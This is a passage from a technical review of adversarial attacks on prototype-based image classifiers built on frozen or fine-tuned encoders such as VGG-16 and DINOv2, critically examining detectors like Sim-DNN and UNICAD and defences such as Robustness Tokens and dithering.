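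The choice of layer had little effect. Embeddings from the second-to-last block usually performed as well as those from the last block or slightly better, but the study tested only these two blocks. The number of prototypes mattered more. On the capsule images, going from five to fifteen prototypes per class raised the AUC of the rules from 0.78 to 0.85.

GastroNet-5M is larger than ImageNet, so size may explain part of its advantage. The team split the data by image rather than by patient. If images of the same patient ended up on both sides of the split, the scores would overstate accuracy on new patients.

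A large general encoder can sometimes classify medical images well without medical pretraining. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3 clearly outperformed earlier models at classifying three-dimensional CT scans, using features combined from individual slices. Its results were less convincing on capsule endoscopy, where the small DINOv3 model reached 76.4% accuracy. General encoders can also fail almost completely. Odonnat and colleagues found that linear layers on the final outputs of large DINOv2 and DINOv3 models reached only about 5% on RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells.

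### Clean accuracy and resistance to attack

None of these experiments measured accuracy under adversarial attack. Angelov and colleagues name such attacks as a risk for both the embedding and the distances to prototypes, but did not test any. Mannix and colleagues claim that ComFe improves robustness, but they mean accuracy on unusual images, including sketches, artworks and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that older networks often misclassify. On ImageNet-A, ComFe raised the accuracy of the small DINOv2 model from 18.9% to 26.4%. Nobody altered those photographs to fool ComFe, as an attacker would by searching for the most damaging change to each image.

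High accuracy on clean images does not imply robustness to attack. Clean accuracy depends only on which prototype is nearest, while robustness also depends on the margin and on how much the encoder amplifies changes to the image. Voráček and Hein's AlexNet-based classifier, for example, was accurate on clean images but failed completely under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

Clean accuracy therefore does not show whether freezing helps or harms robustness. Fine-tuning tightens the classes, which can widen the margin relative to the distances between them, but it also changes the weights that determine how much the network stretches input perturbations. ViT-B's 3-point gain on CIFAR-10 could come with higher or lower robust accuracy.

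Checking the distance to the nearest prototype is not a reliable defence either. Images that IDEAL misclassified without any attack tended to be far from every prototype, but an attacker can alter an image so that it falls close to a prototype of the wrong class, and a distance threshold would then accept it.

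## Backbone comparisons under attack: VGG-16 and DINOv2

A few research groups have attacked prototype-based classifiers built on VGG-16 or DINOv2, and there are published scores for one of these classifiers, UNICAD, with both encoders. UNICAD does better under attack with DINOv2. This is weak evidence that DINOv2 itself is more robust, because UNICAD also removes noise from suspicious images, and the reported attacks do not seem to have targeted the whole system.

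UNICAD builds on xClass and Sim-DNN, two earlier systems from the same group at Lancaster University. All three rely on the idea that an unfamiliar or tampered image should be less similar to the stored prototypes than an ordinary one.

### Detecting attacks from a drop in similarity

Soares and Angelov (2019), in *Novelty Detection and Learning with Extremely Weak Supervision*, designed xClass to notice when images of a new class begin to arrive. For each image, xClass computes a score λ between 0 and 1, the similarity to the nearest prototype. It keeps a running mean of these scores,

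μᵢ = ((i − 1) × μᵢ₋₁ + λᵢ) / i,

and treats an image as possibly new if

λ < μ − mσ.

σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is how many standard deviations below the mean a score must fall to trigger the rule. If the mean is 0.8, σ is 0.1 and m is 3, any image scoring below 0.5 triggers it.

Soares and Angelov tested xClass on road scenes, leaving the rainy-day images out of training. An ordinary VGG-16 classifier classified the rainy scenes as night with almost 90% confidence. xClass detected the drop in similarity, created a new class and reached 99.12% accuracy on the unlabelled images. However, the experiments included no adversarial attack, so none of the rainy scenes had been altered to resemble night scenes.

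*Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 conference paper by Soares, Angelov and Suri, applies the same rule to adversarial attacks. Its system, Sim-DNN, computes VGG-16 embeddings and stores the training images at local peaks of density as prototypes. If an image's score falls below μ − mσ, Sim-DNN flags it as a possible attack. Otherwise, it gives the image the label of its most similar prototype.

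The test images came from a subset of ImageNet that other researchers had selected because its images are easy to attack. The paper calls this subset ImageNet-R, a name more often used for a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Sim-DNN scored 89.9% on clean images. The table gives its scores under FGSM, PGD and DDN, which searches for a change that is small in Euclidean distance.

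| Attack | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 71.2% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| DDN, 20, 40, 60 steps | 73.2% | 77.6% | 81.1% |

These scores measure attack detection rather than classification accuracy in the usual sense. The paper defines them as the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the number of all images, where a positive is an image flagged as an attack. On attacked images alone, the score is the share flagged, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. On clean images alone, it is the share not flagged, whether or not the program labels them correctly. The scores rise with the strength of the attack, as expected of a detector, since larger changes are easier to notice. Yet the paper compares them with the classification accuracy of ordinary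 networks, such as a VGG network at 68.7% on clean images and 0% under every attack.

If the formula means what it appears to mean, Sim-DNN raises a false alarm on about 10% of clean images. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 images out of 100,000. At the PGD detection rate of 66.1%, Sim-DNN would detect about 66 of them but also flag about 10,100 clean images, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be altered.

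Sim-DNN's score, λ, can also be misleadingly high for an input far from every prototype. λ is the similarity to the nearest prototype divided by the sum of the similarities to all prototypes. With two prototypes of width 1 and the Cauchy similarity 1/(1 + d²), an input at distances 1 and 3 has similarities 0.5 and 0.1, so λ is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. An input at distances 10 and 30 is ten times as far from both prototypes, but its λ is higher, at 0.90. The score falls when an input is about equally far from several prototypes.

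An attacker who knows the rule can also manipulate the threshold, because Sim-DNN updates the mean as new images arrive. If 1,000 images averaging 0.8 are followed by 1,000 averaging 0.4, the mean drops to 0.6.

Like IDEAL's distances, the score also does not reveal an attack that moves the embedding close to a prototype of the wrong class. Before Sim-DNN, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) had found evidence that attacks can do this without being designed to. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, they attacked prototype networks that identify bird species. In their own network, attacks that failed to change the label still lowered the similarity scores, and they suggested using this drop to detect attacks. In the standard ProtoPNet, however, an attack produced high similarity to prototypes of the wrong species, so a test for low similarity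 would tend to miss the most harmful attacks.

### How UNICAD processes an image

*UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) added a way to recover the correct label after the similarity test flags an image. The system works in five steps.

1. An encoder turns the image into an embedding, with 4096 numbers for VGG-16 or 1536 for DINOv2.
2. The system compares the embedding with stored training images from each class, again chosen at density peaks. It keeps about 0.17% of the training set, which is roughly 85 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
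3. If the similarity score is above the threshold μ − mσ, the image gets the label of the nearest prototype and processing stops.
4. If the score is below the threshold, a denoising autoencoder rebuilds the image. This is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, trained here to leave out adversarial noise.
5. The rebuilt image goes through the encoder and the similarity test again. If it now passes, it gets the nearest prototype's label, and the system records the original as an attack. If it fails again, the system declares a new class and makes a new prototype.

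Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.3. Writing x for the original image, x′ for the rebuilt one and f for the encoder, the loss is

w₁ × (mean squared pixel error) + w₂ × (1 − SSIM) + w₃ × (1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))).

SSIM measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. The last term trains the autoencoder to restore both the image and its embedding, so the VGG-16 and DINOv2 versions of UNICAD have different denoisers.

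In the fifth step, UNICAD's rule creates a prototype from a single image, so an attacker could fill the system with spurious classes. xClass, by contrast, waits until several unfamiliar images lie close together before it creates a class.

### UNICAD's results with each encoder

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both versions of UNICAD, for xClass with VGG-16, and for each encoder with an ordinary classifier and no defence. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last row comes from a separate experiment, with training on nine of the ten classes and testing on images of the tenth, trucks.

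| Test | UNICAD, VGG-16 | UNICAD, DINOv2 | xClass, VGG-16 | VGG-16, no defence | DINOv2, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.86% | 92.93% | 80.86% | 92.0% | 97.63% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 74.81% | 77.77% | 49.3% | 0.05% | 56.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 72.63% | 82.29% | 14.2% | 32.12% | 0.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 70.01% | 77.37% | 49.0% | 31.06% | 58.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 64.9% | 76.02% | 47.1% | 22.56% | 17.3% |
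| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 73.09% | 81.10% | 15.6% | 0.11% | 12.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.2% | 79.33% | 0.6% | 0.00% | 0.8% |
| Unseen class | 62.30% | 83.38% | 62.30% | 0% | 0% |

UNICAD scores higher with DINOv2 than with VGG-16 in every row, by 12 points on clean images and by 3 to 11 points under attack. Much of that lead is therefore present before any attack. However, UNICAD keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy with VGG-16 under five of the six attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, for example, it keeps 93% with VGG-16 and 84% with DINOv2.

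xClass comes close to showing what the denoiser contributes. It uses the same encoder and similarity rule as the VGG-16 version of UNICAD, and the two have identical clean accuracy, but xClass has no denoiser. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it scores 0.6%, against 73.2% for UNICAD. Prototypes on VGG-16 thus gave almost no protection against this attack by themselves.

When Lopez Pellicer and colleagues passed denoised images to an ordinary classifier, accuracy under attack was 9 to 14 points higher than with the full prototype-based system, for both encoders. With DINOv2, the ordinary classifier reached 90.55% under PGD at ε = 0.01 and 93.7% under Carlini-Wagner. The researchers attribute the full system's lower scores to its ability to explain decisions and detect unseen classes. They acknowledge that they did not run ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time.

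The unseen-class test shows a clearer difference between the encoders. With DINOv2, UNICAD recognised 83% of the truck images as unfamiliar, compared with 62% for VGG-16. But all the test images were trucks, so a system that called everything unfamiliar would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would need each version's false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and the paper reports neither those rates nor the value of m.

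### Inconsistencies in the attack results

Undefended VGG-16 has a reported accuracy of 0.05% under PGD at ε = 0.01 but 32.12% at ε = 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the attack budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every change available at a smaller one. Either PGD missed effective changes at ε = 0.3, or someone entered the two numbers in the wrong order. Swapping them would bring them close to the FGSM results, which are 31.06% at the small budget and 0.11% at the large one. It would also reduce DINOv2's lead over VGG-16 at ε = 0.01 from 57 points to 25.

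Another oddity is that two versions of the denoiser, one trained with features from VGG-16 and the other with features from the deeper VGG-19, have the same results to two decimal places in six of seven tests. Separately trained networks would hardly ever agree this closely, so at least one row may contain copied figures.

UNICAD's scores also rise with the budget. With DINOv2, accuracy under PGD is 77.77% at ε = 0.01 and 82.29% at ε = 0.3. This larger budget is more than nine times the common 8/255, and it is enough to turn any image whose pixels all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 into a uniform grey. No classifier could recognise such images, so the scores at ε = 0.3 cannot be robust accuracies. Based on the paper's FGSM results at ε = 0.03, the true values at ε = 0.3 are at most 64.9% for VGG-16 and 76.0% for DINOv2, and probably near zero.

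The likely explanation is that the team computed the attacks on the undefended classifier and then ran the altered images through UNICAD. Strong noise is easy to detect, and the autoencoder had trained on FGSM images with the same budget of 0.3. The results at ε = 0.01 also support this explanation. FGSM lowered the VGG-16 version's accuracy to 70.01%, while PGD lowered it only to 74.81%. PGD should be at least as damaging as FGSM when it uses the gradients of the system under test.

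The Carlini-Wagner results have a similar problem. This attack keeps its changes small, so its images usually lie just across the decision boundary of the model it attacked, and a slight change by the denoiser can move them back. The paper also reports the 73.2% and 79.33% without stating a limit on the size of the attack's changes.

The paper does not describe an adaptive attack. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), adaptive attacks have defeated most proposed defences. UNICAD's hard similarity threshold has no usable gradient, like the edge-counting encoder in the fence example, but an attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder, which is an ordinary network. An adaptive attack could therefore aim for an image that stays close to a wrong prototype after denoising. It could also skip the denoiser by raising the first similarity score above the threshold.

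The evaluation may not have caught even accidental cases of this. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked images at the final step, after denoising. If they sent every attacked image to that step, the scores leave out errors on images that the first test would have missed. Suppose the first test flags 70% of attacked images, the denoiser rescues 80% of those, and the rest keep their wrong labels. Accuracy would then be 56%, but an evaluation at the last step would report about 80%.

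Nakka and Salzmann found that a ProtoPNet's accuracy under attack depended heavily on which network the attack was computed on. They trained the ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 encoder to recognise car models and attacked it with PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 75.5% under attacks computed on a DenseNet, a different type of convolutional network, 27.8% under attacks computed on another VGG-16, and 0.00% under attacks computed on the ProtoPNet itself. UNICAD's scores of 65% to 82% could also fall far under a white-box attack on the whole system.

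### Differences between the two versions

The VGG-16 and DINOv2 versions of UNICAD differ in many ways besides encoder design, so comparing them could not have isolated the effect of that design, even with a flawless attack.

| | VGG-16 version | DINOv2 version |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
| Embedding dimension | 4096 | 1536 |
| Pretraining | 1.3 million labelled images | 142 million images, no labels |
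| Further training on CIFAR-10 | 10 epochs | None |
| Denoiser's feature loss | Computed with VGG-16 | Computed with DINOv2 |

The paper does not specify which DINOv2 model it used. The embedding has 1536 numbers, which matches the class token of the giant model, but joining two 768-number vectors from the base model would give the same length. The paper also does not specify whether the attack changed the original 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images or enlarged copies. An image enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels for an attacker to change independently.

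*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) removed several of these differences by comparing eight ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on the same ImageNet images. One was trained with labels and seven with self-supervised methods, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The heads were linear layers rather than prototypes. The table gives the accuracy of four of the encoders on CIFAR-10 under a one-step FGSM attack.

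| Pretraining | Frozen, clean | Frozen, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 91.4% | 42.8% | 96.2% | 62.3% |
| DINO | 93.9% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 77.8% |
| MoCoV3 | 94.7% | 33.0% | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| SwAV | 93.9% | 19.4% | 96.8% | 79.9% |

Of the eight encoders, the one trained with labels had the highest accuracy under attack when frozen and the lowest after fine-tuning, while SwAV had the lowest when frozen and the highest after fine-tuning. Comparing a fine-tuned encoder with a frozen one, as UNICAD does, can therefore give a different result from comparing two frozen or two fine-tuned encoders. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack for every encoder in this test, so UNICAD's design may have favoured VGG-16, the encoder it fine-tuned. The test used FGSM, a weak attack, but Çağatan and colleagues found the same tendency when they averaged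 over several attacks that compute a separate change for each image. On average, these attacks removed 60% of clean accuracy with frozen encoders and 49% after fine-tuning.

Self-supervision alone does not explain DINOv2's higher scores either. On ImageNet, most of the self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy under attack than the encoder trained with labels, but DINO did not. DINO's accuracy under attack averaged 34.2%, compared with 34.5% for the encoder trained with labels. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites an earlier study that also concluded that DINO's training makes a classifier no more robust to adversarial examples than supervised training does.

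The effect of architecture depended on the training method. With DINO, attacks removed 55% of a ResNet's clean accuracy and 42% of the clean accuracy of a vision transformer about four times as large. With MoCoV3, the ResNet lost 46%, a transformer the same size as DINO's lost 51%, and a transformer closer in size to the ResNet lost 61%. Crediting DINOv2's scores to its transformer design would therefore require testing its training method on another architecture.

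### The prototypes can reverse the ranking of encoders

Nakka and Salzmann compared VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 encoders under attacks on the complete classifier, but did not include DINOv2. All three encoders were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, and each classifier had ten part prototypes per class.

Nakka and Salzmann noticed two weaknesses in ProtoPNet. Prototypes of similar birds lay close together, so an attacker had to move an embedding only a short distance to change the predicted class. Other prototypes represented background such as water, which many species share. To address this, they added an attention map that weights each location in the image by its importance for the class. During training, one penalty pulls the important locations towards prototypes of the right class, and another pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class. This widens the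 margin at the locations that matter for the decision.

The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 for the car models and 8/255 for the bird models. The car models had ordinary training, while the bird models had adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images.

| Encoder | Cars, no prototypes | Cars, ProtoPNet | Cars, separated prototypes | Birds, ProtoPNet | Birds, separated prototypes |
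|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28.8% | 2.2% | 47.8% | 10.3% | 28.6% |
| VGG-19 | 23.8% | 4.4% | 51.2% | 9.6% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 16.3% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 18.4% | 19.9% |

ResNet-34 was the most robust encoder on both datasets with ProtoPNet, but the least robust on both with separated prototypes. It was also the least robust of the three car models without prototypes. A ranking of encoders with one head may therefore not hold for another, even if both use prototypes. The fine-tuning also differed between heads, so these results do not show whether the ranking would change with frozen encoders.

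ProtoPNet did worse on cars than the network without prototypes for all three encoders, so comparing images with stored examples does not always make a classifier robust. On birds, the separation penalties let a VGG-16 network without adversarial training reach 21.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 80.4% on clean images. A comparable network with adversarial training but no separation penalties scored 16.9% under attack and 54.9% on clean images. The network with the penalties made its predictions from the attention branch alone, so the benefit had reached the encoder and did not depend on the prototype head.

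These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. The PGD attack took only ten steps, and the study did not use AutoAttack, which appeared the same year. For the network with separated prototypes, the attack targeted the attention and prototype branches at the same time. Attacking only the branch that makes the prediction might lower accuracy further.

### Later tests with DINOv2

*UNICAD* reports that the undefended DINOv2 encoder kept 56.8% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, only slightly below the 58.9% under one-step FGSM, which suggests that the PGD attack was weak. Work since then gives little reason to regard DINOv2 as robust by itself. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 withstands blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that its performance collapses under an ordinary PGD attack. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls it extremely vulnerable even to attacks not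 designed for a particular task.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) reports the kind of test that UNICAD lacks. The system detects defects in photographs of industrial products. It stores the patch embeddings of a few flawless examples, computed with the frozen small DINOv2 model, and scores each patch of a new image by the distance from its embedding to the nearest stored one. This resembles similarity-drop detection, except that a large distance indicates a defect instead of an attack.

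Such a detector is difficult to attack because a tiny change to the image can switch which stored patch is nearest, which makes the gradient jump. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance smoothly and used its gradients for PGD. With four reference images per product and a budget of 8/255, the attack lowered the AUC on the MVTec-AD benchmark from 97.5% to 25.8%. An AUC below 50% means that defective products now tend to look more normal than flawless ones. An attacker can therefore push the distance to stored examples in either direction, which is what someone would need to do to defeat the threshold in Sim-DNN or UNICAD.

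They then built a defence somewhat like UNICAD's. It scores eight slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median score, because shifting the image disturbs the alignment between the adversarial noise and DINOv2's patch grid. A small network also maps disturbed embeddings back towards clean ones. The table compares the original PGD attack with an adaptive one, which averages its gradients over random shifts and passes them through the defence.

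| Benchmark | Clean AUC with defence | Original PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The adaptive attack lowered the score on MVTec-AD by a further 9 points and left the detector only slightly better than chance on MPDD. On VisA it was marginally weaker than the original attack, so it had probably not found the worst possible changes. The defended detector's scores fell steadily as the attack budget grew, reaching 67.0% on MVTec-AD at 16/255 under the original attack. Khan and Krawczyk take this decline as a sign that the robustness is real. UNICAD does not show this sign, because its scores rise with the budget.

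Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, still describe the adversarial robustness of prototype networks as little understood, but testing standards have improved. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) evaluates a prototype classifier on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and with PGD under three norms. The classifier's robustness comes from training the embeddings of attacked images to align with prototypes of clean ones, so the results do not show whether VGG-16 or DINOv2 is the better frozen encoder.

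## Direct attacks on frozen encoders

An attacker who can't see a classifier's prototypes can still attack its encoder. If the encoder is public, as DINOv2 is, the attacker can use its gradients to look for a small image change that moves the embedding far. DINOv2 has almost no resistance to this. Several defences recover much of the lost accuracy, but they have been tested mostly against attackers who ignore the defence or simulate it only roughly.

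### Attacks that ignore the head

An untargeted feature attack pushes an embedding as far as possible from where it started. If cosine similarity is the measure of closeness, the attacker looks for the change η that minimises

cos(f(x + η), f(x)),

while changing no number in the image by more than ε. A targeted feature attack instead picks a second image g, usually from another class, and pulls the embedding towards it by minimising

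‖f(x + η) − f(g)‖

under the same limit. Neither formula contains a prototype, a label or any other part of the head, and PGD can solve both. The targeted version dates from 2016, when Sara Sabour and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network's internal representation of each one closely matched its representation of an unrelated picture.

The targeted attack works against a secret head because the head receives only the embedding. If x + η and g have the same embedding, every head gives them the same label. The match need not be exact, because the margin certificate guarantees that any image whose embedding is closer to f(g) than g's margin gets the same label as g. For example, if g has a margin of 3 and the altered image's embedding is within 2.5 of f(g), the classifier gives both images the same label. The attacker doesn't know the margin, but can choose a typical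 photograph of the target class, whose embedding is probably well inside that class's region.

An untargeted attack does not guarantee a wrong label, even if it moves the embedding a long way. Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with the "cat" prototype at 0°, the "dog" prototype at 70° and a photograph of a cat at 10°. Moving the photograph's embedding by 90° in one direction puts it at 100°, only 30° from the dog prototype, so the label changes. If it moves 90° in the other direction, it lands at −80°, where the cat prototype is still closer. With many classes, a wrong prototype will usually end up closest, but how often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

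### Feature attacks on DINOv2

Brian Pulfer and colleagues at the University of Geneva ran the untargeted attack on DINOv2 and other encoders in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They subtracted the average embedding before computing cosine similarity, and each attack took 50 PGD steps. The attacks were gentler than their nominal budget of 8/255 suggests, because the group also aimed for a fixed overall distortion of 40 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

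The table shows results on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. The group trained two heads on top of the frozen encoder, one to classify the images and another to segment them (label every pixel). Segmentation scores are out of 100 and measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Attack | Classification, small | Classification, base | Segmentation, small | Segmentation, base |
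|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 97.0% | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Features: class token | 7.9% | 11.8% | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| Features: patch vectors | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Features: both | 2.0% | 2.1% | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Aimed at the classification head | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| Aimed at the segmentation head | 40.6% | 43.9% | 9.2 | 8.9 |

Attacking the patch vectors, which requires no knowledge of the head, damaged classification about as much as attacking the classification head itself. The attack on the segmentation head left more than 40% of the classifications correct. Testing with an attack computed against one head can therefore underestimate how vulnerable another head on the same encoder is.

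Two further tests come closer to prototype classification. In the first, image retrieval, a program ranked stored photographs of buildings by how similar their embeddings were to the query's. On the easiest queries, the attack cut mean average precision from 82.1% to 0.6% for DINOv2 small, from 85.7% to 1.6% for base, from 87.9% to 1.0% for large and from 85.2% to 7.4% for giant. The second test used CLIP, with captions serving as prototypes, and the attack cut top-1 accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%. The attack did not use the stored photographs or the captions, so hiding the prototypes would not have helped.

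Pulfer and colleagues also found that feature attacks succeed more often against small encoders, which they attribute to the lower dimension of the embedding. The comparison cannot establish this cause, because the giant DINOv2 model has four times as many embedding dimensions as the small one but also about 54 times as many weights. Even the giant model scores only 7.4% in the retrieval test, which is close to total failure.

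*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes another attack that needs no knowledge of the task. It targets the encoder's self-attention.

### Earlier tests of DINO

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), which predates DINOv2, Rando, Naimi and colleagues tested whether self-supervised training makes a vision transformer harder to attack. They compared DINO with ordinary supervised training on the same base-size architecture, and also tested a smaller DINO model and a ResNet-50. They used white-box attacks on the whole classifier, including its head. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

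| Attack | DINO, small | DINO, base | Supervised, base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 49.6% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 17.3% | 8.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The base DINO model did better than its supervised counterpart at the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, but worse under FGSM at ε = 0.03. PGD at ε = 0.03 defeated every model. Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised training do not differ significantly in robustness. DINO's lead at ε = 0.001 has little practical value because that budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round the changes away.

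They also tried to defend the small DINO model by freezing the encoder and training only the head on attacked images. This worked for very small attack budgets but failed for larger ones, even with three hidden layers in the head. In their plots, the embeddings of attacked images from different classes overlapped, and they suggest that freezing the encoder prevented the head from separating them. A prototype head has the same problem because it receives the same embeddings.

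### Transfer from a public encoder to a private one

Many classifiers use a modified public encoder, or an encoder whose identity the owner keeps secret. An attacker must craft adversarial examples on a public model and transfer them to these classifiers.

Attacks transfer most easily between encoders of the same family. With PGD at ε = 0.03, Rando and colleagues found that images attacked on the base DINO model reduced the small DINO model's accuracy to 5.2%. The same images left the supervised transformer at 31.4% and the ResNet-50 at 48.5%. Attacks computed on the ResNet-50 only reduced the base DINO model's accuracy to 68.4%. An attacker who guesses the training method correctly can therefore succeed even with a model of the wrong size. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, which covers 18 encoders, attacks also transferred more often between sizes of one family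 than between families, but some failed even within a family.

The Geneva group then measured how much fine-tuning protects. They fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet in two ways and attacked the results with images computed on the public originals. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that it adds to some layers. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The table gives accuracy on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes under the feature attack. (MSN is another self-supervised encoder.)

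| Encoder | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection. Attacks that used the original model's classification head damaged the LoRA versions even more, leaving the DINOv2 version at 5.0%. Full fine-tuning blocked most of the transferred attacks, even though the encoders had started from public weights.

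This is a real advantage of full fine-tuning over freezing, but it depends on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 model scored 92.4% against attacks on a different network, and an attacker who had the fine-tuned weights could run a white-box attack instead. Secrecy may also have affected earlier comparisons of encoders. In UNICAD, for example, only DINOv2 kept its public weights, so an outsider could have had an exact copy of that encoder but not of the VGG-16 encoder.

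### Robustness Tokens

Full fine-tuning of a large encoder is expensive, and it makes stored prototypes out of date. *Robustness Tokens*, also from the Geneva group, proposes a cheaper way to make a private version of DINOv2. The defender adds ten extra vectors, called tokens, to the sequence of patch vectors that enters the transformer. The encoder's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the tokens r to maximise

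cos(f(r, x), f(x)) + cos(f(r, x′), f(x)),

where x is a clean image and x′ is the same image after a feature attack on the original encoder. The first term keeps clean embeddings where they were, and the second pulls attacked embeddings back to the clean ones. Training took about 200 steps of eight images each.

The group tested eight versions of DINOv2: all four sizes, each with and without register tokens, which are extra vectors that a later release added to clean up the attention maps. The feature attack used 30 steps and a budget of 8/255, again with an overall distortion of no more than 2.5 brightness levels. It lowered the average cosine similarity between attacked and original embeddings to between 0.01 and 0.12, an angle of 83 to 89 degrees. For embeddings scaled to unit length, that is a distance of 1.33 to 1.41. xDNN initially treats two vectors as similar if they are less than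 0.52 apart.

The table gives results for the four versions without register tokens. The accuracy columns are for a linear layer on ImageNet.

| DINOv2 model | Similarity, attacked | Similarity, attacked, with tokens | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked, with tokens | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
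| Base | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Large | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.3% | 62.9% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Giant | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.3% | 63.1% | 85.2% | 85.6% |

Across all eight versions, accuracy under attack was below 1% without the defence and between 30.5% and 69.9% with it. Under AutoAttack, the defence raised the accuracy of the small, base and large models from 0.3%–1.9% to 24%–60%.

The similarity column comes from the feature attack, which ignores the head, while the accuracy column comes from a standard PGD attack that raises the linear layer's classification loss. The accuracies below 1% therefore do not show how much an attack that ignores the head would lower accuracy. The different attacks may also explain why the small model has the highest similarity with tokens but the lowest accuracy.

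Part of the damage seems to involve a few coordinates that take extremely large values inside big transformers. Attacks on the large DINOv2 model sharply reduced these values, and the tokens restored them to normal. The group suspects this is why larger models gained more from the tokens, but the tokens also helped small models, which lack such large values.

The main weakness of the evaluation is that every attack ignored the tokens. The group assumes that the defender keeps the tokens secret, but calls the attacks white-box because the attacker knows everything else. These attacks are really transfer attacks from the public encoder to a private variant of it. The group concedes that an attacker might train substitute tokens and use them to compute the attack, which would take little computing power because the training converges quickly. The experiments don't measure how well this would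 work, so the accuracy of 30% to 70% is an upper limit on what the defense would achieve against an informed attacker.

### Changing the image before it reaches the encoder

A defender can also leave the encoder unchanged and process each incoming image. The Geneva group had acknowledged that its feature attack fails when the attacked image is resized or flipped, but Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Dithering Defense* that this offers little reassurance. They attacked the small DINOv2 model in the building-retrieval test with a budget of 3/255. PGD lowered precision from 84.5% to 0.5%, and mirroring the attacked images raised it to 82.0%. A stronger attack called SIA, which averages its gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered precision to 4.0% even with mirroring.

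Their own defence, Floyd-Steinberg dithering, is an old printing technique. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, so each area keeps roughly the right average colour. This breaks up the fine pattern of the attack. The table gives retrieval precision with three levels per colour.

| DINOv2 model | Clean | SIA | Clean, dithered | SIA, dithered |
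|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.5% | 0.6% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| Base | 88.2% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Large | 88.9% | 1.6% | 88.6% | 88.9% |

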